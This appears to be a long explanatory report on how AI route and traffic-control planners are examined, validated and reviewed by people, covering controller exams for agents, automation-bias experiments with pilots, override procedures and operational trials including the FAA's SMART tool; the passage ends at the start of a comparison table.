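In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used the twin to give AI agents a version of the exam that trainee controllers take at NATS. Trainees prepare for the exam with a five-month course and about 30 practice exercises in an invented sector called Medway. The researchers adapted the exam in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors.

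The agents could practise on the training exercises but did not see the exam in advance. The exam consists of three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watches each one, writes a report and grades the agent from "not achieved" to "fully achieved" in four areas:

- Safety means keeping aircraft apart and making sure that they will stay apart.
- Controlling covers the choice and timing of instructions.
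- Planning means anticipating traffic and conflicts.
- Coordination means delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height and place.

A separate assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each area is satisfactory. An agent passes only if all four are satisfactory. The exam leaves out radio speech and human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from a mistake.

Human grades are useful only if instructors broadly agree. Carvell and colleagues tested this with 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each scenario independently. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, another measure of agreement, was 0.64, but this is not separate confirmation because with seven graders it corresponds to an average correlation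 of about 0.58.

Agreement was clearly better than with randomly shuffled grades, and about as consistent for machines as for people. But 0.59 is only moderate agreement, so one instructor's grade for one exercise is weak evidence. Using three exercises and a separate assessor reduces this problem.

### How Hawk and Falcon did

Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its designers drew from interviews with controllers and from training materials. Falcon is an optimiser that adjusts the planned path of every aircraft until it finds a safe and efficient solution. Hawk's developers then revised the agent, and it took the exam again in August 2025. The table shows which areas the assessor judged satisfactory.

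| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well in coordination because its designers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one of these errors affected two other sectors. By August, every aircraft left at the right level, and Hawk was also identifying conflicts and moving aircraft into position earlier.

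Hawk's improvement may not carry over fully to new traffic. The researchers appear to have used the same three exercises in both rounds, and the developers had received detailed comments after the first round. The exam for human trainees has 12 versions, so a later test could use exercises that are new to the agents.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gives another reason why one agent failed. The team had shortened how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon concludes that the design is sound and that the code needs to be faster. He may be right, but a controller's tool has to work in real time, so only another exam can show whether he is.

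### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

Neither agent let two aircraft get closer than the limit of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so a program that checked only the recorded positions would have given both full marks for safety. But the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk, and several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety.

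Instructors expect a controller's instructions to keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose aircraft A is level at 30,000 feet. B is at 28,000 feet, 24 nautical miles away, and the two are closing at 8 nautical miles a minute. The controller tells B to climb to 32,000 feet. If B climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above A after two minutes, when they are still 8 nautical miles apart, and the recorded positions will break no limit. If B climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, the aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles while less than 400 feet apart vertically.

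A safer instruction would stop B at 29,000 feet until the two have passed each other. This keeps them 1,000 feet apart however slowly B climbs, even if its radio fails.

The absence of a breach was also weak evidence because each exam lasted only 90 minutes. Even with no loss of separation in that time, the true rate could be as high as two an hour, at 95% confidence. The exercises used the training college's aircraft model, which lacks the random variation described above, so an instruction that worked only if an aircraft climbed as predicted was more likely to succeed in the exam than in real traffic.

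Numerical limits can still measure safety if they apply to what could happen as well as to what did. Let $U$ be a set of possible conditions, including slow climbs, strong winds and lost radio contact. With no further instructions, the aircraft should satisfy

$$\forall u \in U,\ \forall t: \quad d_{\text{horizontal}}(t,u) \ge 5\text{ NM} \;\lor\; d_{\text{vertical}}(t,u) \ge 1{,}000\text{ ft}$$

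Keane and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, which they call technical safety. A good test would be to run it on Hawk's exam and see whether it finds the seven problems the assessor found. Any of the seven it didn't flag would be missed violations, and any extra problems it flagged would be either false alarms or mistakes the assessor overlooked. Engineers could then use the instructors' judgement to improve the rule, which a validator could apply to every instruction.

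### Does Agent Mallard check itself?

Agent Mallard, the rule-based planner introduced earlier, puts this kind of test inside the planner. Kent and colleagues designed it for airspace with fixed parallel lanes. It works in five steps:

1. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, ignoring conflicts.
2. It simulates all the plans in the twin and takes the earliest conflict.
3. It classifies the conflict by the two aircraft's vertical movements, headings and speeds, then looks up a ranked list of manoeuvres for that type. For a head-on conflict, it might move both aircraft into parallel lanes.
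4. It changes only the part of each plan that caused the conflict and simulates the whole sector again.
5. It accepts the first set of plans that passes. If three successive changes do not produce one, it goes back and tries other manoeuvres.

If every option fails, Mallard sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. In their tests, Kent and colleagues count this as a failure. Controllers who reviewed Mallard's logic found it broadly familiar, but the agent has not yet taken the full exam.

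The simulation can reveal that a standard manoeuvre would create a new conflict with a third aircraft, however high the manoeuvre is on the ranked list, but it cannot reveal an error in the twin. If the twin makes a type of aircraft climb too quickly, Mallard will choose an instruction that depends on the fast climb, then approve it because the simulation shows the same climb. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the twin's data or models would affect Mallard's decisions.

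Trying plan after plan until one passes makes the test less reliable, as in a long repair loop. Suppose a manoeuvre would lead to a loss of separation in 5% of possible futures, and the planner tests it in 20 random ones. It has a 36% chance of passing all 20. If the planner tries five such manoeuvres, with different random futures for each, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. The chosen manoeuvre would have only a 0.6% chance of passing a separate check in 100 new futures.

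Mallard's simulation is therefore a useful self-check but not independent validation. An independent validator would run as a separate program, with new random futures and a different model of how aircraft climb and descend. The exam needs the same precaution, because if Mallard predicted flights with the same program that moved the aircraft in the exam, its predictions would be more accurate there than in real airspace. Before the project's planned shadow trial on live traffic, researchers could compare Mallard's predictions with recorded flights that neither the agent nor the twin has used.

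## The dispatcher or controller who approves the plan

When a planner runs in advisory mode, staff see its plans and decide whether to use them. If a validator has already removed the plans that break a hard constraint, the dispatcher or controller still has to judge whether a lawful plan is wise. Experiments with airline pilots suggest that people judge this less well after seeing a computer's suggestion.

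### What a person adds

A dispatcher can consider things that the validator has no rule for and that often nobody has written down. The validator tests a plan against the forecast it receives, but a dispatcher who has watched summer storms over Texas knows that two of them can merge whatever the forecast shows, and may want a wider gap between them before sending a flight through. The dispatcher may also notice that a captain sounds exhausted even though their duty hours are lawful, or know that a small airport soon runs out of aircraft parking when a larger one nearby closes.

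People are much worse at repeating the validator's work. Nobody can test a route against 20,000 traffic restrictions or add up a pilot's flight time over a 672-hour period in two minutes. If 10 unlawful plans a year got past the validator and dispatchers noticed one of them, nine would still be flown. Approval also gives little protection against a wrong data feed if the dispatcher's screen shows the same feed. It is mainly useful for catching plans that are lawful but unwise, because no other check covers those.

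### Pilots who saw a computer's suggestion

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 airline pilots who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Three groups of ten pilots each used a different version of a planning tool. In the first version, pilots drew their own routes and the computer worked out fuel and times. In the second, they could also ask for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. In the third, the computer proposed a route as soon as it found a problem, and pilots could still use the other tools.

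All the pilots worked through the same four flights. The third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the program would propose a poor route. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, and its default settings produced an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. A validator that checked only fuel, crew hours and closed airspace would probably have accepted it. Four in ten of the pilots who saw this route proposed automatically chose it, compared with one in ten of those who had drawn routes unaided.

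The four pilots had thought about the computer's route before accepting it. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the storms. Several rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence near the end, then went back to the computer's route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

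*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, correctly reports that four times as many pilots accepted a poor plan. But the difference was four pilots instead of one, and a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The first flight gives firmer evidence that suggestions influence people. Nine of the ten pilots in each group that could get a suggestion took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who drew their own. Most of the other eight kept further from the storm, and either choice was reasonable.

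Pilots working without suggestions also chose some inefficient routes. On the second flight, four of the ten unaided pilots went south around a storm and into a headwind, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. On the third flight, one unaided pilot chose a detour that burned 24% more fuel than the sensible route.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports results from 27 dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots in the experiment, and concludes that an early suggestion can change both how people assess the situation and which plan they choose.

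In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots a similarly flawed recommendation in a flight simulator. The pilots were an hour from Hamburg when the airport closed. The computer ranked Hanover, the usual alternate, first, but did not account for all the other aircraft diverting there. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

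| Experiment | Help from the computer | Pilots who fell into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | None with choosing a route | 1 of 10 |
| | Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 |
| | Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Airport data only | 1 of 8 |
| | Data with coloured warnings, before and during the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| | Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
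| | Warnings before the emergency, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between 1 and 6 pilots was statistically significant. The airline's preferences, which pilots could ask for, also included Hanover, so the computer was not the only influence. But the researchers had told every pilot that the system did not account for anything missing from its table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors. In the group with recommendations alone, the two pilots who thought of the traffic had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

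### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this bias leads people in aviation both to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The second error is the greater concern when a validator has checked the plan, because the dispatcher or controller may take the absence of a storm warning as reassurance. In an experiment the report cites, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI, and they corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

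Professionals may do better than such volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others paid online workers to judge questions they had no stake in. But the pilots in the Hamburg test were also experts on a familiar task, and six out of eight still missed the traffic.

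*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured two kinds of error when West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft with a computer's help. Automation bias here meant switching to a wrong answer on the computer's advice, and algorithm aversion meant rejecting good advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

Attempts to reduce either error, accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, can increase the other. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people saw how confident the system was in each piece of advice. When its confidence was low, they rejected more of the bad advice but also accepted less of the good advice, and took longer. The confidence scores made no difference to accuracy overall.

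### Why an acceptance rate says little

Dispatchers accepted about a third of the suggestions in Alaska Airlines' trial of its AI planner. That figure could reflect careful review, poor suggestions or too little time to read them. A high acceptance rate is equally ambiguous, as two hypothetical reviewers show. Each sees 100 lawful proposals, 10 of them unwise.

| Reviewer | Good proposals accepted | Unwise proposals accepted | Acceptance rate | Unwise proposals caught |
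|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100% |
| B | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0% |

If $b$ is the share of proposals that are unwise, $h$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects, the acceptance rate is

$$A = (1-b)(1-f) + b(1-h)$$

If 1% of proposals are unwise, a dispatcher who rejects all of them will have an acceptance rate just one percentage point lower than an otherwise identical dispatcher who rejects none of them. Ordinary differences in preference between dispatchers would hide that gap.

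*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate, and lists three ways they define excessive reliance. The first is accepting suggestions more often than the system is right. Reviewer B does not do this, because B accepts 90% of suggestions and the system is right 90% of the time. The second is accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones, which B does, accepting 100% of the wrong ones and 89% of the right ones. Under the third, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right alone at a higher rate than they accept right suggestions in cases they would have got wrong alone. To apply this definition, an airline has to know what the dispatcher would have done without the computer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises the same problem with counting how often people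 agree with an AI system, because agreement does not show how the advice affected them.

An airline can directly measure how well dispatchers catch bad plans by planting some among the real ones. Airport security already tests screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. A planted flight plan should pass the validator but contain a fault that experienced dispatchers agreed on beforehand, such as a diversion to an airport that is about to fill up. The software must block the release of a planted plan, even if the dispatcher approves it.

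The airline should record how long each review takes along with the test result. A dispatcher who takes 20 minutes over each plan cannot do the job, even if they catch every planted fault, and an approval after four seconds means the plan was not read. As with a validator, the airline should also record how often the same people reject good plans.

If a dispatcher catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. That sample is too small for ranking individuals, so the airline should pool results across a team. Planting too many faults would also distort the result, because staff who expect a fault in one of every 50 plans will look harder than they would for a real fault that turns up once in 1,000.

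### Designing the approval screen

Showing the reasons for a plan seems worthwhile. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who could see the reasoning behind advice accepted and rejected it more accurately, and reached correct decisions faster. But explanations can also increase over-reliance. According to the summary of earlier experiments in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Unlike a paragraph of fluent prose about why the route is efficient, a margin such as "+2 min" meets that condition, because a dispatcher can compare it at once with the queue at the runway.

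Each margin also needs a definition. In the Hamburg study, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the figures covered, for example whether fuel at the destination included the final reserve. Controllers have less time to read than dispatchers. For *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) held workshops with expert controllers and designed their display around short reasons that a controller can act on. Workshops show what controllers find acceptable, which may differ from what helps them catch errors.

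Removing the recommendation and showing only information is not clearly better. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles decided faster and more accurately with recommendations. Extra information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though they seemed to examine the information more closely without one.

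Asking people to decide before they see the computer's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Some pilots in the Hamburg study suggested this, and one compared it to a captain who holds back an opinion so that the first officer can think independently. But people dislike the extra step and get no help while they take it. A dispatcher could shorten the step by entering only which side of the storm to pass and the main worry about the flight. That takes a few seconds, which a controller with two aircraft converging may not have.

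Offering several options is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Layton and colleagues recommended showing the best route on each side of a storm but did not test this, and they warned that people might fixate on the options shown. The Hamburg system recommended up to three airports, and six of eight pilots still fell into the trap. Its options all came from one scoring formula that ignored traffic. Options probably help more if they serve different goals, such as saving fuel or staying furthest from the weather.

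The reasons to limit proposals per hour are that a dispatcher has time for only so many proper reviews, and the general finding that people correct less when correction takes effort. If a proper review takes four minutes and a dispatcher can spare 15 minutes an hour, the limit is three full reviews. The airline can check its limit by comparing the share of planted faults dispatchers catch in quiet and busy hours. The planner also has to rank its proposals so that urgent ones do not wait behind minor fuel savings.

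### Does a pass mark make people careless?

A green "PASSED" beside each plan could free the dispatcher to concentrate on weather and crew, or lead the dispatcher to believe that nothing is left to examine. None of these experiments tested a validator's mark, but the Hamburg study came close. Its system marked slightly wet runways in red, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways harmless. One said it made him look more favourably at Hanover. In other cases, pilots treated the absence of a warning as confirmation of a choice they had already made.

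Hiding the mark would not solve this. If the validator removes every unlawful plan, a dispatcher knows that any plan on the screen has passed. A better approach is to replace the single mark with the result of each check and a list of what nobody has checked:

- Fuel: 80 kg above the minimum.
- Duty: 2 minutes below the limit.
- Closed airspace: clear.
- Not checked: storm movement, congestion at the alternate, crew fatigue.

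The last line should change with the flight, because staff stop reading a warning that never varies. Even a warning that varies may not be enough. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies partly on awareness; according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. But the Hamburg pilots knew that their system had blind spots, and most of those who were given only recommendations still missed the one that mattered.

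An airline can test this on its own staff by showing half of the planted proposals with a single pass mark and half with the list. It would need about 80 proposals in each half to detect a difference as large as 60% versus 80% caught.

### Who answers for an approved plan

A US dispatcher who approves an AI system's plan has the same legal duties as one who wrote the plan by hand. The rules on joint responsibility with the captain and on signing the release do not mention software. A validator's pass can support the dispatcher's belief that the flight is safe, but it cannot replace anyone's signature. The FAA can also suspend or revoke the dispatcher's personal certificate.

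The airline is also responsible, because Section 121.533 gives it operational control of its flights. It cannot fairly send a dispatcher 40 proposals an hour and then blame the dispatcher for approving a faulty one. Records of how long dispatchers spent on each review, and whether they caught planted faults, would show whether the airline had made it possible to review the proposals properly.

### Overruling a rejection

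A dispatcher who disagrees with the validator's rejection of a plan may be right, or may just want the flight to leave. The reason for the rejection should determine who is allowed to overrule it.

| Reason for rejection | Who may overrule it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit with no exception | Nobody before departure | The rejected plan and its replacement |
| Legal limit with an exception | The people named in the law, such as the captain and airline for a duty extension | Names, time and grounds |
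| Company rule | The person named in the company's manual | Name and reason |
| Wrong input data | Nobody; staff correct the data and run the check again | Old value, new value and its source |
| Suspected error in the validator | A second qualified person, after checking the plan against the law by hand | Both names and the calculation |
| Emergency in flight | The captain | The decision, and any rules broken |

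In an emergency, US law (§ 121.557) lets the captain depart from the rules as far as safety requires, but whoever declares the emergency must send the FAA a written report of any deviation. A dispatcher must send it within 10 days of the emergency, and a captain within 10 days of returning to base. A controller's tool should similarly let the controller act first and give a reason later, because there may not be time to type an explanation before acting.

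When a dispatcher or controller overrides the validator's rejection of a plan, the record should keep the original "rejected" verdict and add who overruled it and on what evidence. The planner should not receive the override as a precedent, or it may start to propose plans that need overriding.

Dispatchers get into the habit of overriding a validator if most of its rejections are wrong. Validator B in the earlier comparison rejected 99 unlawful plans and 59 lawful ones, so 37% of its rejections were false. If the planner improved until only 10 plans in 10,000 were unlawful, the same validator would reject about 10 unlawful plans and 60 lawful ones, and 86% of its rejections would be false. Dispatchers would learn to expect every rejection to be a mistake, and a real violation would surprise them. The airline should count overrides for each rule and examine what happened afterwards. If dispatchers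 keep overruling the same rule and keep being right, engineers should correct the rule.

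## What operational trials have measured

In an operational trial, staff use the software on real flights, in whatever weather occurs and with data that is sometimes late or wrong. NASA, airlines and the FAA have all tested route planners this way. They mostly highlight the minutes and gallons of fuel saved, and sometimes the share of proposals that staff accepted. They much less often report how many proposals broke a hard constraint, which is the figure validator developers would want most.

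### From shadow mode to wide use

A cautious trial has four stages, and each one exposes more flights to the system's mistakes.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | Move on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The system runs on live data, but staff handling the flights do not see its output | Faults caused by real data; how often the planner breaks limits | A second implementation of the rules finds no breach in 30,000 accepted plans | The validator accepts an unlawful plan |
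| Advisory mode | A few trained staff see the proposals and decide whether to use them | Whether staff catch unwise plans; real savings; workload | Staff catch at least 80% of planted faults, in busy hours as well as quiet ones | Staff approve plans without reading them |
| Limited use | All staff in one region or altitude band use the system every day | Effects of storms, outages and many reroutes at once | The system has been through a storm season and a data outage | Near-limit plans or caught violations rise above a level set in advance |
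| Wide use | Staff use the system everywhere | Rare events and regional differences | Monitoring continues | The same signals appear in any region |

The figures in the table are examples, and an airline may have good reasons to choose others. It should write down its chosen figures before the trial starts, because almost any result can be presented afterwards as a reason to expand. It also has to decide how software changes affect the count of clean plans. If engineers replace the planner after 20,000 clean plans, those plans provide little evidence about the new version.

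A system can be widely used without having much authority. The FAA's SMART, for example, now covers the whole country, but staff can still reject any of its recommendations.

Shadow mode produces evidence quickly. An airline with 1,500 flights a day could check 30,000 plans in 20 days, although those days might include no thunderstorms. But crews fly the plans that people made. If the planner proposes a left turn and the crew flies straight on, nobody learns whether the turn would have worked, and the planner's next proposal starts from a position that its own plan would not have led to.

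Project Bluebird intends to run its air traffic control agents in shadow mode on live London traffic after the simulator exam described earlier. Its 2026 papers still describe this as a plan, so the exam remains the project's main evidence.

### NASA's weather routes at American Airlines

Dispatchers plan wide detours around forecast storms, and aircraft often keep flying them after the storms have moved because nobody has time to review the routes. NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes software continuously re-examined flights in the airspace of the FAA's Fort Worth centre and alerted American Airlines staff when it found a simpler route that would save several minutes.

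*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) covers 31 July to 31 August 2012. The Dynamic Weather Routes software took account of storms, conflicts with other traffic, crowded sectors and active special-use airspace, which is reserved at times for activities such as military training. It did not take account of fuel reserves or crew hours, so dispatchers remained responsible for those.

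American's dispatchers and air traffic coordinators rated 45% of the routes they evaluated as acceptable, either as proposed or with changes. Together, these routes could have saved 470 minutes of flying. But the researchers estimated that only 12 flights received a new clearance as a direct result of the tool, and that these saved 67 minutes, about a seventh of the potential total.

The savings shrank because an aircraft could turn only after the dispatcher had sent the route to the crew, the crew had requested it, and a controller had agreed. *Predicting the Operational Acceptance of Route Advisories* (Evans and Lee, 2017) notes that dispatchers rejected or changed some of the tool's routes, and that controllers rejected or changed many of the resulting requests. A trial that counts only the savings the software predicted will therefore overstate the benefit several times over.

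In the same month, staff rated 83 routes acceptable, and two of these would have taken the aircraft through a crowded sector within the next 30 minutes. McNally and colleagues take the low number as a sign that staff used the congestion data on their screens, which seems fair. But with only 83 routes, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 8%. The figure is close to a violation count, but sector capacity is a planning limit that managers can relax, so it does not measure how often a route would have broken a legal minimum.

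The trial continued for two more years. *Dynamic Weather Routes* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2015) estimates savings of 3,290 minutes on 526 flights between January 2013 and September 2014. The estimated savings averaged about six minutes a flight, close to the first month's average, on about 25 flights a month.

### A route adviser in the cockpit

NASA also tried giving the planner to pilots, under the name Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests, or TASAR. The software ran on an electronic flight bag, the tablet-like device that pilots use for charts and manuals. It read the aircraft's position and route from the onboard systems, received the positions of nearby aircraft, and looked for route or altitude changes that would save time or fuel. If the pilots liked a suggestion, they requested it from a controller by radio or data link.

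The software screened its suggestions for nearby traffic, bad weather and restricted airspace. The traffic check was meant mainly to avoid wasted requests, because a controller will refuse a route that brings aircraft too close together. Controllers kept responsibility for separation. The device could read data from the aircraft's systems but not send commands to them.

*Initial TASAR Operations Onboard Alaska Airlines* (Wing, Burke and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of the software on scheduled flights. The best-known savings figures are forecasts from before that trial, which involved only a few aircraft. NASA estimated that the airline could save more than a million gallons of fuel and $5 million a year if it used the software across its fleet.

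Even a careful record of approved requests could overstate how much the software saved, because controllers often offer shortcuts without being asked. If the crew requests a direct route at 14:00 and the controller would have offered it at 14:10, the software saved only what the flight gained by turning ten minutes earlier.

### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

In 2020, Alaska Airlines ran a six-month trial of Flyways, software that compared possible routes using forecasts of weather, wind and traffic and proposed changes to dispatchers. It found possible improvements for about 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted about a third of its proposals. The affected flights saved an average of 5.3 minutes each, and Alaska put the total saving at 480,000 gallons of fuel.

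If those shares are right, dispatchers changed about one flight in five, and the average saving across all flights was about one minute. The pandemic had also removed much of the usual traffic, which probably made direct routes easier to get, so the result may not hold in busier airspace.

An accepted route still needed a lawful dispatch release, including the usual fuel check. That protects passengers, but it means the trial's headline figures cannot show how well the planner kept to the limits. Alaska would have learned more about safety by recording why dispatchers rejected proposals.

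Alaska has since claimed fuel savings of 3% to 5% on flights longer than four hours. This is plausible because long flights offer more routes to choose from, but the figure covers the flights that benefit most, so it should not be applied to the whole airline.

### SMART: from three airports to the whole country

Air Space Intelligence, the company behind Flyways, also built SMART for the FAA. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* describes the FAA project as a significantly bigger test for the company. Alaska's results only partly support SMART, because a dispatcher adjusts one flight at a time, while SMART is meant to relieve congestion across many flights.

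The FAA originally described a gradual start for its SMART software. In June 2026, an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). Broderick reported in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* that the FAA planned to expand from there as it validated the process.

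Limited operations began on 21 September 2026 with flights at Washington's three main airports. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "We slow roll this," and anticipated gradual improvement by the next summer, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. In October the FAA added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions. On 10 November it announced expansion to all 22 en-route centres.

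That was 50 days after the launch. The evaluation was planned to last 90 days, until about 20 December. Ending the limited stage early could be reasonable if the FAA had set a criterion in advance and met it, but its announcement did not include one.

### Who reviews a SMART recommendation

A recommendation passes through several hands before an aircraft changes its route:

1. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and recommends a new route or departure time.
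2. FAA specialists review it at an operations centre in Washington, which is staffed around the clock.
3. The FAA's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, passes it to the facility responsible for the airspace.
4. Local managers at that facility accept or decline it.
5. The airline can also accept or decline it.

Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. If an airline accepts a reroute, its dispatcher and captain must still follow the usual rules on fuel and crew hours.

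The accounts of this chain describe people reviewing recommendations but do not mention a separate program that checks each recommendation against hard constraints. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short public description, lists airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions and "operational constraints" among the things the system analyses. It does not mention reserve fuel or duty time, so those checks are best done at the airline, which has the data.

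The five steps also offer less protection than they appear to if they all rely on the same data. A wrong storm forecast could lead SMART, the specialists in Washington and the local manager to the same mistake. The airline might catch it with its own forecast. But some airlines use Air Space Intelligence's software for dispatch, and if that software uses the same forecast as SMART, the airline's check would fail for the same reason.

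### The FAA's account and its critics' questions

Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that the FAA and the Department of Transportation said SMART went through phased operational testing, staff training and assessments before it expanded beyond the Washington region. Davis gives no number of test cases, pass mark or results.

More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on 9 October to pause the rollout. Shepardson, in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, quotes their complaint that they had "not seen any safety evaluation and testing reports". AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* lists their questions, which are sensible ones for any trial:

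- How would SMART perform in severe weather or when equipment fails?
- What standards must it meet before the FAA deploys it elsewhere?
- Who is responsible if a recommendation contributes to a safety incident?

Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they wanted to know whether the FAA had measurable standards for safety and reliability. They also questioned why the agency had started in congested airspace instead of somewhere simpler. A trial in busy airspace provides more cases per day and shows whether the tool helps where delays are worst, but it leaves less room for error.

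The FAA's 10 November announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training, according to Pope (2026), *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*. On 24 November, House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, who had also led the request for an audit, asked for the validation data by the end of the month and for details of the backup arrangements. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

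FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes the October letter's claim, based on unnamed sources, that front-line safety workers had heard of the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all". The controllers' union has confirmed that it took no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, which is a narrower claim.

Davis describes SMART as predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, so another fear, that it might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, fits a language model better. SMART could still make a wrong forecast with high confidence.

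The FAA's strongest defence is that SMART only recommends schedules and controllers still separate the aircraft, so most mistakes should cause delay rather than danger. But a poor recommendation could send too many flights through one gap between storms and make controllers' work harder. Nobody can rule that out without data, and Duffy's descriptions of the technology do not help because they conflict. He called SMART essentially "dumb AI" in October, and The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* later quoted him saying that it "uses super intelligence".

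The nationwide ground stop of 13 November came three days after the expansion. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights that day, so any comparison of delays before and after the expansion must separate the effects of the outage from those of SMART.

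### What the SMART figures leave unclear

On 10 November the FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, and that the average reroute shortened the flight by 10 minutes and saved almost 80 gallons of fuel. Later that month the count was over 200, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

Pope and AVweb place the 180 flights in the Washington area, while The Dallas Morning News, citing the Department of Transportation, says they were across the United States. The wider area seems more likely, because Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights accepted SMART reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November alone.

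The average of 10 minutes also means little until the FAA explains what baseline it is measuring against. The department gave The Dallas Morning News the example of a cargo flight from Tampa to Dallas–Fort Worth that arrived 12 minutes early. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports an FAA example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. These may be different flights, or they could be the same one if the FAA had expected it to arrive 30 minutes late and counted the saving from there.

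The fuel figure also needs explaining. Eighty gallons in 10 minutes is about 24 kg a minute, while the jet in the invented example burned 40 kg a minute. The rerouted flights may have included many small regional jets, or some of the reroutes may have saved time without saving much distance. The FAA could resolve this by publishing the aircraft types and the planned and actual times.

Saving time on one flight can delay another. The cargo flight from Tampa was scheduled to reach Dallas when more aircraft were due to land than the airport could handle. Its early arrival may have eased that peak or delayed another aircraft. Determining which happened requires the total delay across all the affected flights.

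Delta also said that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. Dispatchers in the Flyways trial accepted about a third, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because two groups of FAA staff had already reviewed the Atlanta recommendations and could have dropped the poor ones. If the FAA published the reasons for the eight refusals, they would be more informative than the 50 acceptances.

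The table compares what the four trials screened and counted.

| Trial | What the software took into account | Who else could stop a proposal | Savings reported | Broken limits reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
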